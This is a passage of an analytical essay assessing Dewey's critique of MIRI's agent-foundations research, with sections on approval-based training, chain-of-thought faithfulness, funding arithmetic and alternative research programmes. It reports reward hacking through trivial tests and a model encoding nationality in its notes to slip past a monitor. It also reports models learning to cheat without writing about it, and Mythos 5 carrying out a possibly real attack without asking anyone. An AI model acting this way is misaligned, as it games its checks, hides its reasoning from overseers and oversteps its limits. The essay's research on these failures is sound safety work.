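Dewey expected the approach to suit ordinary machine learning, and part of it did. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published a way to train a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained with such feedback to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. The same year Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers using a list of written principles. Training on feedback and written principles has since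 become standard for AI assistants.

But the people who give this feedback mostly judge finished answers, not the reasoning behind them. They also tend to reward a model for telling them what they want to hear.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, depart further from Dewey's proposal. Developers train them largely on whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests, so faulty reasoning that happens to succeed earns the same reward as sound reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had also tried scoring individual steps while developing its R1 model, without success. Steps were hard to define and judge, and using a learned grader made reward hacking more likely.

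There is some evidence that scoring steps can work. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, which found that supervising each step of a mathematical solution worked better than supervising only the result. Their grader trained on steps picked out a correct solution for 78% of problems, against 72% for one trained on results. However, mathematicians largely agree about which steps are valid, much more than people agree about the steps in a business decision.

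Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, came closer to Christiano's proposal. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what happens later, so a system can learn to set up a trick now and profit from it afterwards. Their method instead trains each action on

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The actual later results don't count. Filan (2025), who interviewed one of the researchers, describes the standard as a human's sense of whether actions are generally good.

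In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model write tests for a program and then write the program. As an illustration, say that any valid tests earn 5 points, trivial tests lead to 10 more because any program passes them, and thorough tests lead to only 6 more. Ordinary training counts the later points, so it favours the trivial tests by 15 to 11. Their method replaces the later points with an overseer's estimate of how useful the tests will be. If the overseer gives trivial tests 1 point and thorough ones 4, the method favours the thorough tests by 9 to 6. In the experiment itself, which used its own rewards, ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests, while their method produced better programs.

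The overseer in this example only needs to see little value in trivial tests, and doesn't have to recognise the trick. That supports Dewey's claim that approval can block failures nobody has specifically foreseen. But the method doesn't prevent a single action from fooling the overseer, and a system may never learn good strategies that people can't understand. In a paper published a year and a half before the break-in at Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because they thought those systems could still do only limited harm.

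Developers made less progress on caution. In 2026 Mythos 5 worked out that its planned attack might be real and went ahead without asking anyone. OpenAI later decided to reward models for seeking clarification or stopping safely, which is close to what Dewey had proposed nine years earlier.

### Whether people can trust the written reasoning

Reasoning models write in human language, so people can read their reasoning even if nobody trained the models on human approval of it. Dewey's safeguard also requires that the steps people approve be the steps that produce the decision.

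Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models disclosed relying on such hints less than 20% of the time in a 2025 study. They were still more faithful than models without this training, though *Lie to Me* notes that one comparison behind this finding used only hints that invited flattery.

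Another test changes the factor that a model gives as decisive. If a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason, researchers can raise the income and resubmit the application. A second rejection suggests that the stated reason was not the real one. *Position* (2026) proposes using such tests for training as well as measurement, so that models learn to explain their decisions more accurately.

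*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence for and against the faithfulness of written reasoning. Models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so the later reasoning plays no part in reaching it. But written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. This is encouraging for safety, since a model may be unable to work out a complicated harmful plan without writing it down. It is less reassuring about simple bad decisions, or about later models that can do more without writing. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) takes the stronger position that the real reasoning happens in the network's internal activity.

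The text may not stay readable either. An early version of DeepSeek's R1, trained without human examples of reasoning, mixed languages in its chain of thought. Rewarding it for keeping to one language made the text easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance, a small example of the tradeoff Dai had predicted.

Training a model on approval can itself make its reasoning misleading. Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications and then decide on them, while a monitor checked its notes for references to nationality, which affected how the loans performed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its notes in a way the monitor missed. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI therefore now advises developers to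 keep automatic graders away from the chain of thought, which is what Dewey wanted people to judge.

Dewey was right that people's judgements would be useful for training practical systems, but developers have not built the safeguard he described, in which people endorse each step that leads to a decision. The incidents of 2026 support Dai's worry that competing developers would choose a method that gets results over one that people can follow. They are not evidence against Dewey's safeguard, because the models involved had not been trained that way.

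Dewey wrote that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more hopeful about HRAD and more pessimistic about technical alignment work in general. The evidence on written reasoning is such a problem, but HRAD doesn't yet offer a way to avoid it. Christiano suggested in 2017 that MIRI might need to look inside the opaque hypotheses its ideal reasoners use, and that the same methods could apply to learned models. An overseer who wants to approve a network's actual reasoning now needs such methods too.

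## How much of this research is worth doing

Few people in this debate think HRAD is worthless. Dewey doubted that it would help much, but he still wanted some of it to continue. As he understood it, MIRI's position in 2017 was much stronger. MIRI held that without significant progress on the problems HRAD studies, an advanced AI system would very probably cause catastrophic harm, and that other safety research was very unlikely to make up for the gap. If MIRI was right, HRAD should come before almost everything else in AI safety, but if HRAD merely has some value, a funder has to compare it with the alternatives and decide how much to fund.

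### Dewey's four figures

Dewey stated his view as credences, the probabilities that he personally gave to four claims.

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| HRAD's descriptions would apply to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Mature HRAD work would help significantly if people did relatively little other alignment research | about 20% |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from people, is more promising | about 75% |
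| Mature HRAD work would help significantly, given a reasonable amount of other research | about 10% |

He put question marks after the 25% and the 75%, and he expected parts of the write-up to turn out mistaken.

Dewey reached the 20% by weighing his doubts about application together with how few AI researchers supported the work. If a theory has to apply before it can help, the 20% and 25% figures imply that a theory that did apply would help 80% of the time, but Dewey didn't use that number to calculate the 20%.

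The 10% isn't a product of the other figures either. Multiplying 20% by the 25% chance that other research is not more promising gives 5%, and that calculation would be a mistake anyway, because the more promising of two approaches can still fail. Let s be the chance that other research succeeds well enough to make HRAD unnecessary. If this is independent of whether HRAD would help, the chance that HRAD is both helpful and needed is

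0.20 × (1 − s)

This is 10% when s is 50%, but Dewey gave no value for s. His 10% is a judgement based partly on deference to MIRI's researchers, who had thought about the problem for years. He thought it wrong to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was as low as 1%.

He favoured some support even at a 10% chance, mainly because so few others would provide it. Suppose the benefit from a field grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that going from 10 people to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. If the field has a chance p of mattering and n people work in it, one more person is worth about p/n. That is 0.01 for a field with p = 10% and 10 people, and 0.001 for an equally valuable field with p = 40% and 400 people. The next researcher should therefore join the smaller field until it has 100 people, even though the larger field is four times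 as likely to matter.

Dewey also noted that MIRI could use more money immediately, whereas other safety grants took a lot of staff time. But he expected most of the value of such grants to come from training people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and HRAD did little for that. He wanted enough HRAD work to keep testing whether it applied to real systems and to give other AI researchers a chance to take it up. MIRI's existing size seemed about right to him for this, and he was ambivalent about paying for more.

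One commenter suspected that Dewey would have called MIRI's size about right even if it had been half or twice as big. The commenter thought that even at 10%, "as many as are available" should work on the problem. That would follow if these people had no better use for their time, but they could often work on other safety research.

### What the reviewers found in 2016

Dewey's doubts rested partly on other people's opinions of the research. For its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work, with a preference for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire would contribute. MIRI sent five papers and results, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about computations like their own.

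Two of four technical advisers reviewed each of the first four papers in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews, two for each of three papers and one for the remaining paper. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep the fifth result, on logical induction, temporarily confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

The reviewers mostly thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The clear exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem-proving program that reasons about its own logic. Its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work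 was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the reviews are weak evidence about its progress. Suppose the probability of real progress starts at 50%, and reviewers are unimpressed 90% of the time when there is none and 85% of the time when there is some. One unimpressed reviewer would lower the probability only to 49%. If real progress would have left just 40% of reviewers unimpressed, the probability would fall to 31%. However, a group that had made no progress could have made the same prediction.

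Later events suggest that the review understated the quality of the best work. In 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI because an outstanding machine-learning researcher praised logical induction, the one result that no outsider had reviewed the year before. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It now saw a much more robust case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. But there was still doubt about whether even a technically excellent theorem had much to do with safety.

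### Whether experts' lack of interest is evidence

Dewey thought that if HRAD were good basic science, a reasonable number of outside AI researchers would recognise it despite MIRI's unusual style. He acknowledged that MIRI stood outside academia, but most of the reviewers had described the papers' aims and conclusions accurately, which he wouldn't expect from people who had dismissed them for social reasons. Researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to specify human values and how to build systems that accept correction. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

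Dewey himself gave the best counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet it had won far fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for this, and kept his high opinion of the work. He thought the cases differed because a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously had persuaded him that it was good, and he knew of no such group for HRAD as a whole. The favourable review later in 2017 partly filled that gap, but it came from one reviewer and covered only one result.

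Wei Dai pointed out that all four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Two of them worked at OpenAI, and when Open Philanthropy considered a grant to OpenAI, it didn't seem to have consulted anyone similarly inclined to be critical, such as HRAD researchers. Dai thought this looked bad for an organisation trying to avoid blind spots.

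One person replied that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out with MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning. The same person conceded that it reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy how it had explained the OpenAI grant. Dai answered by listing other people who knew MIRI's work well, three of whom had joined MIRI since the 2016 grant.

Christiano's assessment complicates Dai's criticism. According to Open Philanthropy, he had thought about these topics the longest of the four advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. This could mean the research looks better to people who understand it, in which case the indifference of researchers who have barely looked at it is weak evidence against it. But Christiano chose to work on something else.

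### What became of the programme

In the year of Dewey's write-up, MIRI (2017) announced that it was exploring new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. The new work needed a lot of engineering, and it became MIRI's main focus until 2020. Soares explained in *2018 Update* (November 2018) that MIRI would no longer share new results by default. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* reported the decision alongside *Embedded Agency*, so at least some of the theory stayed public.

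Dewey was troubled by the lack of outside supporters for this research, but outsiders can't be persuaded by unpublished work or find mistakes in it. For several years, anyone who wanted to judge MIRI's newer work had little to rely on except its staff's confidence in it.

In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its top focus. Stewart, a new member of its communications team, said MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently.

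In August, Abram Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team, that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, and that he had not yet secured funding. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A MIRI staff member told Roko, a forum user, that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

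MIRI stopped prioritising this research because it expected to run out of time, not because anyone had shown that the theory was wrong or useless. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), one employee still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational in discussions of agency. This was a personal opinion from someone with an obvious interest in MIRI's reputation.

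### Who does the work now

The most detailed count comes from Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year with funding from Coefficient Giving. Its 2025 review lists the number of papers in each line of research and, for most lines, a rough estimate of full-time staff.

| Line of research | Papers | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | no estimate |
| Natural abstractions, on how systems form concepts | 10 | 1–10 |
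| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 |
| Sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into features | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 |

Arb Research's *Methodology* says that the review covers the year to 30 November 2025 and gives no total for funding because it does not collate public figures. The reviewers are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. Even if the estimates are off by a factor of two, far more people study the inner workings of trained networks than study ideal agents.

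The funders of Kosoy's agenda include the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British research agency ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving doubted HRAD in 2016 but still funds some closely related theory.

Between 5 and 23 people work on the three theoretical lines that have estimates. Another estimate from 2025 put all of technical AI safety at about 600 people, so these lines would make up roughly 1% to 4% of that total. By the p/n rule, another researcher in such a small field could be worth a lot if p has not fallen.

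### Less time before advanced AI

p has probably fallen, because Dewey's 25% depended heavily on advanced AI looking unlike the machine learning of 2017. Suppose HRAD has a 10% chance of applying to advanced AI that resembles today's systems and a 50% chance of applying to other kinds. Dewey's 25% then corresponds to a 62.5% chance of resemblance. Raising that chance to 95%, because neural networks have continued to improve so quickly, lowers the 25% to 12%. If the other considerations stay the same, Dewey's 10% falls to about 5%. These inputs are only illustrative, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute, and it agrees with what Open Philanthropy's advisers said about deep learning in 2016.

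Even a theory that applies to neural networks has to be ready before very capable AI is built, and the TRACES study suggests that basic research can take decades to produce useful results. Researchers who expect such AI within a few years therefore have reason to prefer work that could do so sooner. That reason would no longer hold if there were an agreement to halt development for decades. MIRI now campaigns for such a halt, under which its old research would be most useful.

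A commenter on Dewey's write-up argued that the value of HRAD also depends on whether AI capabilities rise suddenly or gradually. People might get only one attempt if the rise were sudden, so they would need the fundamentals right. If it were gradual, they could test systems, see warnings and fix problems as they arose. A gradual rise strengthens the case for testing and repair when failures show early, as those of 2026 did, but it would not rule out a treacherous turn.

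### The risk of speeding up AI

Wei Dai worried that a theory of good reasoning could speed up dangerous AI. A practical account of logical uncertainty, for example, might help anyone build a more capable system, whether or not they cared about its goals.

Progress on safety can do harm overall if it brings advanced AI forward by more time than it saves safety researchers. Suppose safety researchers need 10 more years and advanced AI is 12 years away, which leaves a margin of two years. If a new theory saves the researchers one year but brings advanced AI forward by three, they will finish in nine years, just as advanced AI arrives, with no margin left.

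HRAD has probably done little of this directly, and little for safety, because hardly anyone has applied it to a real system. Its influence as inspiration is harder to measure. Two researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired them, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on Hutter's theory, though nobody can say whether DeepMind would have progressed more slowly without it.

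Keeping results secret reduces the risk but makes the results harder to check. The risk isn't unique to HRAD, since a better understanding of trained networks may also help developers make them more capable. A funder who takes Dai's worry seriously should ask which research helps safety most relative to how much it speeds up AI development, but so far no one has good measurements of this for either kind of work.

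### Other basic sciences of AI

The general case for understanding AI before relying on it supports other approaches as well as HRAD. Dewey called HRAD one approach to the basic science of AI, and thought that MIRI wouldn't rule out others but knew of none that looked as valuable. At least two others now have a good claim to be as valuable.

Interpretability is the larger of the two. Its researchers start from trained networks, so they need no separate argument that their theory applies to real systems. They found the "toxic persona" feature and the belief states of a small transformer. But an explanation of one network may not apply to the next, more capable one.

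The other is learning theory, which studies why training produces one behaviour and not another. Suppose a system has learned to answer 0 to the input 0 and 1 to the input 1. The rules y = x and y = x² both fit these examples, but for the input 3 they give 3 and 9. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about large models. Infinitely many functions fit the training data, and a model's inductive biases, the tendencies built in by its design and training method, determine which one it learns. In the worst case, the model learns to behave well in training and pursue harmful goals afterwards.

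One question in the agenda is whether a few large-scale variables could describe how billions of parameters change during training, and whether developers could use them to forecast when a model will start to scheme. Such variables would be similar to the reactor physicists' k, and researchers can test candidates on small models today. Learning theory also directly addresses the lack of a theory of how models generalise, which Pachocki described.

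UK AISI treats HRAD as worth building on. It cites Kosoy's work and asks for similar guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware, rather than theoretical stand-ins such as Solomonoff inductors. One problem it poses is to find a way of favouring simple hypotheses that lets an agent plan optimally in a practical amount of time. Solving it would bring part of HRAD much closer to application.

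A newer candidate is cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, argue that engineers have assembled today's AI agents by trial and error, and that six laws of cybernetics could supply the missing principles. One is Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety:

V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R)

V is the logarithm of the number of states something can be in, E is the environment, R is the regulator that tries to control it, and E′ is the outcome. If an environment can produce 16 kinds of disturbance (4 bits) and an agent has only 4 responses (2 bits), the agent cannot reduce the outcome to fewer than 4 possibilities (2 bits).

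The paper also describes how an agent's original task fades as its record of intermediate steps grows. Its remedies include repeating the task at intervals, checking for drift, and asking a person when the goal no longer seems to fit. This work is much closer to what developers need than Löb's theorem is. But engineers could think of repeating the instructions without reading Ashby, and the proposal will have to lead to something they would not have tried anyway.

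These programmes weaken MIRI's claim that HRAD should come first more than the claim that it has value. None of them establishes what an agent should do when its choice is linked to its copies' choices, or what it would mean for a system to approve a successor for good reasons. Those questions will still need answers if they turn out to matter.

### AI systems that prove theorems

Soares and Fallenstein chose basic theory partly because they thought people couldn't safely leave it to AI systems. AI systems can now do a good deal of mathematics. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved problem 728 on a list of Paul Erdős's questions, more or less on their own. One of the tools wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

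Lean can confirm by computer that a proof establishes a given statement, but it can't confirm that the statement is the one worth proving. In this case, Erdős had stated the problem badly, and people had worked out his probable meaning only a few months earlier.

Most of the difficulty in HRAD is of this second kind. In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even one of doing nothing, has this property when the environments include all computable ones. The earlier proof was correct, but the property it established was useless for telling good policies from bad ones, and nobody published the reason for 13 years.

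An AI system that produces theories quickly would make such mistakes more common. Suppose it proposes 1,000 definitions of good reasoning, of which 10 are sound. Expert reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and, by mistake, 10% of the others. They therefore accept 9 sound definitions and 99 unsound ones, so only about 8% of the accepted definitions are sound. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a proof checker accepts almost no invalid ones.

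The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 had scores to work towards, but a definition of good reasoning does not provide any. A misaligned system doing this research could also propose a theory of alignment that suited it.

People can judge a concept without an experiment by checking whether it yields many separate properties that researchers already wanted, as logical induction does. They can also look for counterexamples, such as the agent whose own proof leads it to take $5 instead of $10. Both methods can be part of a fairer test for machine-made theories. Researchers could write down in advance the cases that a theory of counterfactuals has to get right, and hide some of them from the system that proposes it. That would catch theories fitted to the known examples, but only where people already agree on the answer.

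If AI systems take over proving theorems, the scarce researchers will be those who can pose the questions and recognise a bad definition. The few people still working on agent foundations are practising those skills, which is a better argument for funding them in 2026 than the number of theorems they are likely to prove.
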